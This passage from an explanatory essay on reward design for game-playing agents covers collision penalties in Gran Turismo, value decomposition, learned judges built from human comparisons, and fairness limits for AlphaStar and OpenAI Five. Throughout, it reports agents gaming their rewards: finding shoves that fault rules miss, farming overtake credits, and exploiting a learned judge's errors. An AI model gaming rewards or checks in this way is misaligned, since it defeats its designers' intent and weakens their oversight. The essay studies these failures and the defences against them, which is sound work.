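Osei's experiment used a fixed penalty rather than a cap, and the penalised robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. The robot delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, covered none and ended the episode still holding a third, which counts as an offence under Osei's definition. The demonstrations may explain much of this behaviour. The exact guarantee depends on Osei having listed every way to fool the sensor, which is feasible with six actions and 25 squares, but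 nobody can list every way to push a car off a road.

A racing game could still cap the collisions it detects, for instance by handing the car to a cautious scripted driver after its second collision in a race. The player would then experience at most two in that race, whatever the average was.

The limit also has to use sensible units. One per cent of the time sounds strict, but a two-minute lap at ten steps a second has 1,200 steps, so the agent could spend 12 of them, more than a second in all, leaning on other cars. One contact per 50 overtakes is better, but an agent can earn its allowance cheaply. The condition is equivalent to

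contacts − 0.02 × overtakes ≤ 0

which means that every clean overtake earns a credit. With the penalty at 50 points, the credit is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point. An agent could pass a slow car, drop back and pass it again, 49 times if necessary, to make room for one shove on the last lap. Counting contacts per race would remove that incentive.

Yes-or-no costs also ignore severity. A touch of the mirrors and a 100-kilometre-an-hour ram both count as 1, so an agent allowed one contact in 50 overtakes may as well use it where it gains most. Designers can add a second, stricter limit for heavy collisions, but very rare events are hard to measure. If the limit is one heavy collision in 10,000 overtakes, a sample of 500 will usually contain none, even if the agent collides at five times that rate. The OpenWorld experiment came close to this problem. At the 0.1 per cent limit, a sample of 5,000 steps would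 contain only five in lava on average, and could easily contain two or eight by chance.

A contact rate also depends on the other drivers. An agent trained against opponents who all brake late may touch one car in 50 during training and far more when it races beginners.

### Settings in place of limits

Designers may not know in advance what contact rate they want, and would prefer to try a few. Retraining after every change made tuning slow, so *AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) gave animated and robotic characters at Disney Research seven reward weights that a designer can change after training.

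The adjustable Gran Turismo 7 agent of Capobianco and colleagues uses distances, which are easier to picture than weights. Its penalty margin around other cars can be up to two metres lengthwise and one metre sideways. In five-car races, agents with small sideways margins gained more places and won more often, but they also collided more. Agents with large margins backed away when an opponent approached. The margin is still enforced by a penalty, so the agent may enter it whenever the gain is large enough.

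The same researchers trained an agent for Horizon Forbidden West, an action game in which the heroine fights animal-like machines, to follow 20 different combat styles. One group of styles rewarded the agent for removing parts from the machines. Destroyed parts counted as well as detached ones, so the agent used an explosive weapon that often blew off several at once. The researchers call this strategy crude. The designers had described the style clearly enough for another person to understand, but the reward didn't require the agent to remove parts neatly.

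A setting may also fail to control the behaviour it is named after. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained adjustable agents for Snake, Tetris and a team battle game, ran each with 30 combinations of weights and checked whether more weight on an objective produced more of it. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In Tetris, all three settings worked, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.87. In the battle game, the setting for towers had almost no effect, with a correlation of 0.06. In Snake, the setting for corpses worked backwards, with a correlation of −0.66, so a designer who turned it up would have got less of what it rewarded. The usual measures of such agents often failed to distinguish the adjustable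 agents from ones that ignored the settings.

Designers could easily run the same check on a "politeness" setting in a racing game by holding several races at each setting and counting the collisions.

### Finding the term behind a shove

When an agent misbehaves in spite of its penalties, the designer needs to know which part of the reward is responsible. Reinforcement learning algorithms of the kind that trained Sophy learn a value estimate, Q(s, a), which predicts the long-run reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A single total says little about the reasons for an action. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a group at Sony AI that included several of Sophy's developers, trained the network to make a separate prediction for each component of the reward. Since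 the reward is a weighted sum, so is the prediction:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The separate estimates add up to the same total, and the algorithm can use them in its place. Here is an invented example of what they might look like for a car with an opponent alongside in a corner:

| Action | Progress | Passing | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn in on the opponent | 30 | 12 | −6 | 36 |
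| Leave room | 29 | 4 | −1 | 32 |

The agent turns in because of the passing bonus. Progress is the largest number in both rows, but it is almost the same for both actions, so it hardly affects the choice. Without the bonus, turning in would total 24 and leaving room 28, so the agent would leave room. To prevent the shove, the designer can reduce the bonus or raise the collision penalty enough to outweigh it.

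MacGlashan and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called influence, which is roughly how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if a component were removed. They calculate it from slopes because steering and throttle vary continuously. A component's influence depends on how steeply its prediction changes as the action changes, so a large but flat prediction has low influence.

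In one of their examples, a two-legged robot learned to walk over obstacles, with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. Early in training, the penalty had far more influence than the reward, and the agent predicted almost no forward progress. It had learned that standing still was safe. The researchers cut the weight on falling to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 as the robot improved, which increased its progress and sped up learning. The same method might help an overcautious racing agent, with a collision penalty that starts small and grows as the agent learns to drive near other cars.

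In another example, an agent landing a simulated spacecraft made wrong predictions about the landing reward just after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations stayed the same throughout, so the agent couldn't tell how long it had been waiting. Changing the reward weights would not have fixed this. The researchers added a timer to the observations, and the predictions improved. Sophy's July agents, which slowed down for distant cars, also had a problem with their observations, not their reward.

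Splitting the estimate makes learning harder, and the simplest version performed worse than the standard algorithm. With two corrections, it matched the standard algorithm overall across eight test environments. Designers who use Roy and colleagues' method would already have some of this information, because that method trains separate value estimates for the reward and each constraint so that a changing multiplier doesn't disturb the predictions.

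The estimates are the agent's own predictions, so they can be wrong, and they describe only its current policy. In the corner example, the designer can calculate that a lower passing bonus would change that one decision, but has to retrain the agent to find out how it would drive with the lower bonus.

Even so, separate estimates could distinguish two faults that look identical on video. If an agent shoves another car and its collision estimate drops sharply, but not by enough to outweigh the gain from shoving, the penalty is too small. If the collision estimate hardly moves, the agent has learned that this kind of shove goes unpunished. The estimates would probably have shown this second pattern for the agents that evaded Sophy's fault rules, and the team could then have seen that it needed to rewrite the detector rather than change the penalty weights.

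## Could a learned judge replace hand-written penalties?

Sophy's designers kept rewriting their fault rules, and the agent kept finding shoves that the rules missed. A person who watches such a shove on video can usually tell that it was a foul, even if they can't define one. A model trained on enough of these verdicts might learn to make the same judgments, and designers could use it in place of hand-written penalties. Sony AI had too few labelled incidents to try this in 2021. Researchers have since trained one such judge for a commercial game and used an existing model as the judge for Gran Turismo.

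### Rules and standards

Laws can take the form of rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, or standards, such as a ban on driving dangerously. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever has to judge them. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can easily work out how it applies to them, which favours rules.

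Stewards mostly apply standards, and having them do this for an agent in training would take far too long. If the agent touches other cars 100,000 times while it learns and a steward needs one minute per contact, the reviews would take almost 1,700 hours. A formula would take almost no time. A learned judge is attractive because it might apply a standard as quickly as a formula applies a rule.

In Kaplow's terms, though, a learned judge would be an extremely complicated rule that nobody can read, not quite a standard. Once its training stops, its verdict on every possible incident is fixed, including incidents nobody has thought of. Its complexity doesn't stop it from being a rule, because Kaplow treats a law's complexity as separate from when its content is decided.

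### The terms that nobody wrote down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would state what the worker gets for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts never come close, because the people drafting them can't foresee everything, writing it all down costs too much, and a court can't verify some of what matters. Designers of reward functions have the same difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard a faulty reward as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

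Their main example is a worker who is paid for each box carried across a room and finds a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for each box has only the written terms, so it knocks the vase over. An untrained racing agent likewise lacks the unwritten terms that human drivers bring to a race.

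Economists have also shown that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strongly rewarding that part draws effort away from the rest. This is why it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on pupils' test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the point to self-driving cars, where a designer can easily reward a fast arrival but not consideration for other drivers. They suggest that the reward for speed may have to be weaker than it could be. The developer of a commercial racing game can accept a weaker reward more easily than Sophy's designers could in 2021, because its agent doesn't have to beat a world champion.

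Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a court to fill it if a dispute arises, because the court will know more by then. Motor sport does the same whenever it leaves an incident to the stewards. Automating the stewards would mean building a system to judge these incidents as well as writing the rules.

### How online racing games handle blame

Games with thousands of online races a day can't put a steward in each one, so their developers have already had to automate some of the work. The software for iRacing, a subscription racing simulator, "does not attempt to determine fault as it would not be possible" (*Official Sporting Code*, 2025). Everyone involved in an incident gets points, whoever caused it. On paved tracks, drivers get 0 points for light contact with another driver, 1 for leaving the track, 2 for losing control or hitting an object, and 4 for heavy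 contact with another driver. If one incident leads to another, only the most serious counts.

Many official races have a limit, such as 17 points, at which the software removes the driver. Four heavy contacts make 16 points, so a single excursion off the track after that ends the driver's race. The points also feed into a safety rating based on how many corners a driver takes per incident, and drivers need a good rating to enter faster series. Box This Lap's *Assetto Corsa EVO Safety Rating Explained* describes the system as a risk counter, which gives drivers a reason to stay out of dangerous situations even when they have the right of way.

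This rule is easy to apply, but it punishes many innocent people and can't deal with malice. A driver who wrecks a rival on purpose gets 4 points, and so does the rival. iRacing therefore lets drivers protest to human officials, and it tells them that the points from an incident don't indicate how a protest about it will turn out. It goes further for its top events, where iRacing's *2026 Official Rules FIA F4 Esports Global Championship* (2026) provide for a chief steward and other stewards. The result resembles the mixture of penalties that Sophy's team settled on, except that at iRacing a person decides which offences deserve the heavier treatment.

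Polyphony Digital was more ambitious in Gran Turismo Sport, where the software gave out time penalties for collisions during the race, but it had to keep revising the penalties. Gran Turismo's *Penalty Judgement Algorithm Update Notice* (2018) announced that light contact would no longer bring a penalty and that the software would stop judging highly rated drivers more strictly than others. Gran Turismo's *Online Penalty Adjustments Notice (20 March)* (2020) reported another change to the treatment of light contact and collisions. Gran Turismo's *Notice* (2021) said that differences between players' internet connections, a problem that a steward with all the evidence does not face, would no longer lead to severe penalties.

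The notices don't explain how the software assigned blame, so players worked it out for themselves. In the forum thread *Analysis and demonstration of the penalty system's flaw*, one player suspected that the software considered the difference in speed between the cars. It always seemed to blame the car in front for a bump from behind in the slipstream, but the car behind for a bump in a braking zone. The player may have been wrong about the details, but had learned enough to exploit the rules, much as the agents exploited Sony AI's. The player even posted a video of "me exploiting the system to hunt down a dirty driver".

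TechRadar's *A year on, Gran Turismo 7’s penalty system is still fundamentally broken* complained that the game's system still failed to work as intended too often. By 2024 Polyphony Digital seemed to have stopped relying on it alone at the top level. GTPlanet's *New Online Racing Penalties Leave Gran Turismo’s Top Drivers Fuming* (2024) describes reports that drivers in official championship qualifiers were receiving penalties after the race for on-track incidents, apparently only near the top of the standings. Neither company, then, has found a formula it trusts to decide who was at fault in important races.

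In another thread, *GT7 Penalty System*, a player suggested that Polyphony Digital should "Let Sophy learn what is a correct penalty and what is not". Sophy is a driver and hasn't learned to judge penalties, but the idea of learning penalties from examples is sound, and there is a standard method for doing it.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Ask five stewards to score an overtake from 0 to 100 and you will probably get five quite different numbers. Ask them which of two overtakes was fairer and they will agree more often. A reward model is a network that takes in a recording and returns a number, with the numbers fitted to comparisons like these. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the scores r of recordings A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

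P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the model gives a clean pass a score of 2, a pass with a light tap 1 and a shove −1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the clean pass to the tap 73 per cent of the time and to the shove 95 per cent of the time. When two recordings have equal scores, it predicts that people will prefer each one 50 per cent of the time.

Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P for the recording that the person chose. This loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen recording 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Reducing the loss pushes the chosen recording's score up and the other's down.

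Disagreement between people is useful because it shows how close a case is. If three stewards in four prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1 points. If three in four also prefer B to C, the gap between A and C is about 2.2 points, and the formula predicts that nine in ten will prefer A to C, even if no one has compared those two. That prediction assumes that everything people care about fits on one scale. Someone comparing a fast, rough driver with a slow, polite one still has to decide how much a bump matters against a place gained. Designers used to make that trade-off with weights, and it is harder to inspect now that the people comparing drivers make it in their heads.

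### Preference training in Bleeding Edge

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, using Bleeding Edge, a four-against-four combat game released in 2020. Turn 10 had dealt with its players' bad driving by leaving out their data. Jelley and colleagues instead kept all their players' data, including the bad play, and then trained the agent towards the behaviour they wanted, as companies do with chatbots.

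The behaviour they chose was very simple. At the start of a match, players run across a small island to one of three jump pads, which throw them onto the main island. Players use all three, and the researchers wanted an agent that always used a particular one. The agent received only the images on the screen, ten times a second, and returned button presses and joystick movements. Training had five stages:

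1. The agent learned to imitate 9,875 hours of play from 8,788 matches. In 1,000 trials it reached a jump pad 56 per cent of the time, most often the middle one.
2. It then imitated 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, which raised its success rate to 89 per cent and spread its choices more evenly.
3. The researchers recorded 2,400 of its attempts and ranked them. An attempt that reached the preferred pad beat one that reached another pad, which beat one that reached none, and faster attempts beat slower ones.
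4. They fitted a reward model to pairs of these attempts. Built on the agent's own network, the model predicted more than 90 per cent of new comparisons correctly after about 100 examples.
5. The agent practised for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play, with the reward model's score as its reward.

The agent learned to go to the left pad consistently, but when the target was the right pad, it succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time after a day. The problem came from stage 2. Only 1 per cent of the recorded attempts that reached the right pad had begun from the starting points on the right-hand side, so the agent hardly ever reached that pad from there and earned the reward. Jelley and colleagues fixed this by having the agent first imitate the top fifth of the recorded attempts, as scored by the reward model. It then learned to go right within the same practice time.

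A designer of racing agents could easily run into the same problem. A judge that gives a high score for leaving room on the outside of a corner doesn't help if the agent never leaves any, because the judge has nothing to reward.

The reward model scored each attempt after it was over, so it could take into account what an action had led to, as a steward does and Sophy's step-by-step penalties could not. But an attempt in Bleeding Edge lasted at most 100 steps, and a 20-minute race has 12,000. The agent could learn very little from a single score for the whole race about which of its 12,000 decisions was unsporting, so a judge of racing would probably have to score short clips around each contact.

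The experiment tested the mechanics of preference training but did not apply it to etiquette. A program did all the ranking, which was possible because anyone can check which pad an agent reached. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could have labelled 100 comparisons in under an hour, but they expect human labels to be noisier than the program's. That would surely be true of labels for etiquette.

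### Language models that write the reward

Ma and colleagues included sportsmanship in the goal they gave their system for Gran Turismo 7: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They left the wording vague deliberately. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o used this sentence and a list of the quantities available in the game to write ten reward functions as program code. The system kept five and trained an agent with each. GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text), then compared the agents in pairs, and the system ranked them by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the ten results. One of the researchers watched the top-ranked agent and wrote down what was wrong with it, and GPT-4o used the comments to write ten new reward functions. After four rounds, the researchers used the last winner's reward function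 to train a full agent.

The system was supposed to choose which five rewards to keep by checking them against earlier verdicts. That check needed about 100 verdicts before it clearly beat guessing, but the system collected only ten per round, so the check probably contributed little.

For the final test, each agent started last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. Ma and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times and also tried two reduced versions.

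| Version | Final agents within the conduct limits | Final agents that finished higher than Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments, no model as judge | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model as judge, comments from a language model instead of a person | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The best agent from the full system was on average 243 metres from the leading car, compared with 318 metres for Sophy and 549 metres for a human player ranked in the top 5 per cent. That is impressive for a system given one sentence of instructions and a few rounds of comments. The search used about as much training as four complete agents, not counting the training for the final agent.

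The request mentioned sportsmanship, but the test covered contact, track limits and finishing position. An agent met the "conduct limits" in the table if its total time touching other cars and its total time off the track were each no worse than those of the worst of five Sophy agents. Blocking, late swerves and forcing another car wide without touching it would not have counted. The opponents were programs, and no steward or test driver judged the final agents, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that human experts normally do this for agents going into the actual game.

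In the bottom row of the table, without a person's comments, seven of the ten final agents broke the limits, even though the same kind of model still picked the winner in every round. On this evidence, the human comments did more for the agents' conduct than the automated judge did. The difference between the top two rows is small enough to be chance.

### How well did the model judge?

Ma and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with those of ten people who knew the game and were given the same goal. The model agreed with them 74 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent agreement among the people themselves and 50 per cent expected by chance. The model's agreement with them fell to 71 per cent when it had only the game's numerical data and to 63 per cent when it had only the video, so it relied mostly on data that the people never saw. Formula 1 stewards also rely on telemetry,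 but they can interpret video too.

A gap of five points is probably small for ranking partly trained agents, but etiquette is a harder test. First, the agreement rate covers overall preference, and in many pairs one agent may simply have driven better in every way. A more demanding test would pair equally fast agents that treat the car alongside differently. Second, GPT-4.1 received only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever was shorter, of races that lasted between 10 and 30 minutes. It described the driving in 15-second clips, and a language model chose the winner from the descriptions, so any ramming later in the race would not have affected the result.

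Still, the judge had at least a rough way to look up rules that nobody had written down, which no earlier penalty had. Its instructions contained the one-sentence goal and a definition of being off the track, but didn't mention leaving room or who owns a corner. Anything it had learned about sportsmanship came from the text and images that OpenAI had trained it on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the box-carrying robot lacks such a way to look up the terms that nobody wrote into its contract.

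Designers could also write down more of the terms, as Anthropic has done for its language model Claude. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses the document in training, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes the general practice of using AI feedback, guided by an explicit constitution, to reduce human labelling. A constitution for a racing game might firmly forbid driving the wrong way round the track, which software can detect and nothing excuses. It might also explain why a driver should leave room, so that a judge could apply the reason to a corner nobody had considered. Unlike Claude, a network that turns positions and speeds into steering can't read an explanation, so the reasons could reach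 the driver only through the judge's scores.

### Can the agent fool the judge?

One objection is that an agent will exploit a learned judge's mistakes just as it exploited the hand-written rules. Jelley and colleagues describe this as a common failure in the last stage of preference training. The problem may be worse with a learned judge, because a designer can sometimes spot the gap in a written rule by reading it.

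In their own experiments, they also fitted some reward models for comparison that used a random summary of each image in place of the agent's own network, and one of these judges failed badly. For the right-hand pad, the models got worse as they received more comparisons, and ended up correct only about 20 per cent of the time. This was probably because 84 per cent of the successful attempts in the data began at the same starting point, so the models learned to favour short runs from that point instead of runs that reached the right pad. A racing judge could fail in a similar way. If most of the clean passes in its examples took place on straights, it might learn to rate highly anything that happens on a straight.

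One reply is to stop the agent from moving too far from a policy that already behaves tolerably. Designers can subtract a penalty for the difference between the new policy π and the starting policy π₀, with a number β that sets its strength. In the simplest case, a single choice between actions, the best policy is then

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × e^(r(a)/β)

Suppose an agent trained by imitation shoves on 1 per cent of its passes, and the judge mistakenly scores a shove 1 point higher than a clean pass. Training raises the share of shoves to only 2.7 per cent with β = 1, but to 60 per cent with β = 0.2. A large β limits the damage from the judge's errors, but it also limits the improvements. The method also needs a decent starting policy. Players' recordings might supply one, but Sophy was trained from scratch and didn't have one. Jelley and colleagues found the extra penalty unnecessary, probably because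 they retrained only the last layer of the network, which already limited how much the policy could change.

Another reply is to keep correcting the judge. When the agent discovers a trick, people compare recordings of it with recordings of honest driving, and the designers retrain the judge and then the agent. Jelley and colleagues note that the language model Llama 2 went through five versions of its reward model. Sophy's team repeated the same cycle with rules, but they had to write a formula for each new foul, while with a learned judge someone only has to recognise it. This brings the judge closer to being a real standard, since people settle some of its content after seeing what drivers do. People also have to stay involved for as long as the agent keeps finding new tricks.

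Designers can also keep the judge out of training. In Ma and colleagues' system, the agents trained on ordinary program code, and GPT-4.1 only chose among five finished agents per round, so no agent could test thousands of variations against it. An agent can still find a gap in the code, and only the judge can then catch it. The seven agents that broke the limits suggest that the judge often misses such gaps, or that all five candidates were sometimes bad.

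The most practical protection is probably a small flat penalty for every contact, which Sophy's team used in its rules. The learned judge could add to this penalty but not reduce it. The flat penalty would not help against blocking or other fouls without contact, which only the judge could penalize.

Labelled incidents may also be easier to get than they were in 2021. Each time iRacing's officials decide a protest, they produce a verdict on a recorded incident. These verdicts would be a skewed sample, because drivers protest when they feel wronged and seldom report contact they thought was fair. A judge trained on them would also need many examples of fair contact, or it might learn that all contact is a foul and make the agent too timid again.

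## What limits make a contest between an agent and a person fair?

A steward can penalise an agent for shoving an opponent but not for reacting in 30 milliseconds, so developers who matched learned agents against professionals had to decide which of the agents' advantages to take away.

### Means, information and odds

People who ask for a fair contest with a machine may want both sides to have equal physical means (such as comparable controls and reaction times), the same information, or about the same chance of winning. Meeting one of these demands can make it impossible to meet another.

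AlphaStar, an agent that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II, shows how far apart they can be. In StarCraft II, each player builds bases and commands an army in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a version with limits on its view and its action rate, which a professional player had approved as fair. Playing strangers online, it earned a rating of 6,275 with the best of its three races, as the game calls its factions. The researchers also give a formula, based on a model from the game's publisher, Blizzard, for the chance that a player with rating r beats one with rating r′:

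P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r′) / 568)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so two players with equal ratings each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A player rated 3,699 is better than about 84 per cent of ranked players, but the formula gives that player about three chances in a million of beating AlphaStar. The formula may not be accurate for such a large gap in ratings, but the player would clearly lose almost every game. To make the match even, DeepMind would have to weaken AlphaStar far more than the limits on its view and speed do.

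An agent and a person can also have different abilities when they use the same equipment. Gran Turismo Sport accepts steering and pedal inputs 60 times a second. A person with a steering wheel can use this to turn smoothly, but an agent could choose a completely new steering angle each time, which no person's hands can do.

Vinyals and colleagues concede that no notion of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers is universally accepted. They consulted professional players and Blizzard to set their match conditions.

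### Six differences between Sophy and a human driver

Wurman and colleagues likewise wrote that a race between Sophy and people could not be entirely fair, and aimed to make it "fair enough". They compared the two sides on six points.

| | Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception of the track | Had exact coordinates for the track's edges and centre, but could sense kerbs and surfaces beyond the edges only by driving on them | Saw the track less precisely, but could see the kerbs and surfaces |
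| Opponents | Knew the exact position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars, but only as single points | Saw whole cars, but had to use mirrors or the controller to look behind |
| Vehicle state | Knew the exact load and slip angle of each tyre | Had less precise information |
| Controls | Steering, throttle and brake | Also gears, traction control and brake balance |
| Action frequency | 10 actions a second | Smooth control at 60 inputs a second |
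| Reaction time | 23–30 milliseconds | 200–250 milliseconds, a figure often quoted for professional athletes |

People had the advantage in controls, such as traction control, which expert drivers often use at the start of a race. They also seem to have had the advantage in action frequency, but this probably mattered little, because the team tried rates from 5 to 60 actions a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

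There is no common measure for comparing a view of the kerbs with milliseconds of reaction time, so the table can't show which side had the greater advantage overall. Researchers can learn more by removing one advantage and measuring how much worse the agent performs.

### Slowing Sophy down

Wurman and colleagues slowed their agent's reactions by delaying what it perceived by 100, 200 or 250 milliseconds. They retrained it with each delay, using the same network design and algorithm. Driving alone on the Lago Maggiore track, it still set superhuman lap times with all three delays.

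Maggiore was a good place for this test because Sophy's advantage was smallest there. In the time trials of July 2021, it beat Valerio Gallo by 0.217 seconds at Maggiore and beat other drivers by about 1.5 and 1.8 seconds on the other two tracks. If quick reflexes had been the main reason for Sophy's speed, a delay of a quarter of a second should have eliminated its small lead at Maggiore.

An agent on an empty track has little to react to, because the track doesn't change. Sophy also received the track's shape for the next six seconds, so it could plan its braking well in advance. A comparison with Igor Fraga's best lap at Sarthe suggests that Sophy's advantage came from cornering speed rather than reaction time. In most of the difficult corners, Fraga gained a little time by braking later, then lost more because he couldn't take the corner as fast.

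Reaction time matters more in traffic, because no map shows when another driver will brake. If the car ahead suddenly brakes at 20 m/s², it will be travelling 0.5 m/s slower than the car behind after 25 milliseconds, and 5 m/s slower after 250 milliseconds. An agent with human reflexes would have to leave a larger gap or hit other cars more often. Slower reactions might therefore make the race fairer but the agent's manners worse, at least until it had practised in traffic with the delay. The experiment covered only solo laps, so it can't show how much of Sophy's success against other cars depended on its reflexes.

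### Racing from a camera image

Other researchers at Sony AI built an agent that drove without the exact coordinates. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) used a camera view and measurements a car could make on board, such as its own speed. It beat the best human drivers in time trials. Lee and colleagues then extended the method to races against other cars.

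Their agent received an image of 64 by 64 pixels, about one five-hundredth of the pixels in the full picture. The researchers hid the speedometer and track map and masked the rear-view mirror, so the agent could not see behind it. Motion sensors supplied its velocity, acceleration and rotation. The network had a memory, which helped it track cars that had left the picture and estimate their speed. Without the memory, the agent couldn't overtake anyone.

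The agent and Mikail Hizal, who had won Gran Turismo world titles, each started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The agent won by larger margins than Hizal on two tracks and did better than most of his attempts at Sarthe. An agent therefore does not need to know its opponents' exact positions to outrace a champion, at least when the opponents are the built-in drivers.

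The agent did have access to exact positions during training. The part of the system that estimated future rewards used them to evaluate its driving. When this part was also limited to the camera and sensors, the agent failed to win most of its test races. The game also paused during training until the agent had chosen each action, so it learned without time pressure.

In the delay experiment, Sophy still had its exact coordinates, and the camera experiment did not impose human reaction times. Neither experiment included human opponents on the track. An agent with both limits might still beat the best drivers, but the two results together don't prove that it would.

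### OpenAI Five's reflexes and eyesight

Two agents for strategy and team games played against people under stated limits. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019.

The game runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five observed and acted on every fourth frame. The agent could detect an unexpected event only at its next observation, and its response took effect four frames after that, so the total delay was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. The researchers compare this with a human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds in controlled experiments, and think people are probably slower in a real game. They chose the four-frame interval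 partly to bring the agent closer to human speed and partly to save computing time.

An agent and a person with similar average reaction times can still react differently during a game. OpenAI Five took no longer to react when the game was busy, while a person looking at another part of the map may take seconds to notice an attack.

At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing what its team could see, while a human player has to click on different parts of the map to get the same information. The same network controlled each of the five heroes with almost identical inputs, so every hero's controller had the whole team's view, whereas human teammates have to talk to share what they see. Berner and colleagues do not believe these differences biased the comparison much. They say that training from screen images would have required many times more computing, so they had no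 version that played from the screen to test this.

The human champions, OG, also had to accept limits. They had practised the full game, but OpenAI Five could play only 17 of its 117 heroes, and the match excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

OpenAI's agent had roughly human reaction times, but they did little to make its games against the public even. In four days of public play, it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. People abandoned 3,140 of those games, a few probably for technical or personal reasons.

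### How an average can hide a burst

In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), reported that the agent averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. The agent's delay between observing and acting averaged 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking or reactions.

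Critics objected that people could not match the agent's action rate at its peaks. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. It added that Wünsch's average was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, which repeat a command while the player holds them down.

Here is an invented minute in which a person and an agent have the same average:

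| | 55 quiet seconds | 5 seconds of fighting | Whole minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 275 actions, 5 a second | 25 actions, 5 a second | 300 actions |
| Agent | 220 actions, 4 a second | 80 actions, 16 a second | 300 actions |

During the fight, the agent acts at a rate of 960 actions per minute. If pulling a damaged unit out of danger takes one action, the agent can do this 80 times while the person does it 25 times. The average does not show this difference, even though the fight may well decide the game. The true gap may be larger, because some of the person's 25 actions are probably repeats of the same command.

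In the discussion of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a former semi-professional player called the whole debate about action rates misguided. The player argued that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very quickly, so a speed limit would remove part of the skill the match was meant to test. This is a reasonable point about thinking speed, but an agent also doesn't need time to move a mouse, and a count of actions can't distinguish faster decisions from faster physical execution.

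Another complaint was that AlphaStar received data on all the visible units on the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera around to see them. DeepMind trained another version that had to use a camera and found it almost as strong in internal tests. However, Komincz beat a prototype of this version that had trained for seven days. That was only one game, but it left room for doubt about DeepMind's conclusion.

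### The limits DeepMind added

The version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues tested online in 2019 had to move a camera to see an area fully, and could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told Rock Paper Shotgun (*We spoke to Google about their AI that can play*) that it also had limits over longer periods to keep its average rate reasonable.

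A five-second limit is much harder to evade than a one-minute average, but it still allows short bursts. Twenty-two actions in five seconds averages 264 per minute, but the game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acted at every step could in principle use all 22 in about one second and then wait for four. As a safeguard, DeepMind compared the agent's peak rates with those of human players. In games with the Zerg race, AlphaStar's highest recorded rate was 1,192 actions per minute and the human players' was 4,199, as counted by the game. Rock Paper Shotgun pointed out that this comparison favors the agent, because people often repeat commands. Vinyals and colleagues also say that agents' and people's actions are hard to compare, because a computer can precisely carry out a different action at every step.

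AlphaStar's reactions had two sources of delay. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes after several seconds. It would therefore take roughly 300 milliseconds or more, on average, to respond to an unexpected attack at a random moment. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said in an online question-and-answer session that an earlier version had first learned how long to wait from recordings of human games. Some of the delay was therefore copied from human players rather than imposed by DeepMind.

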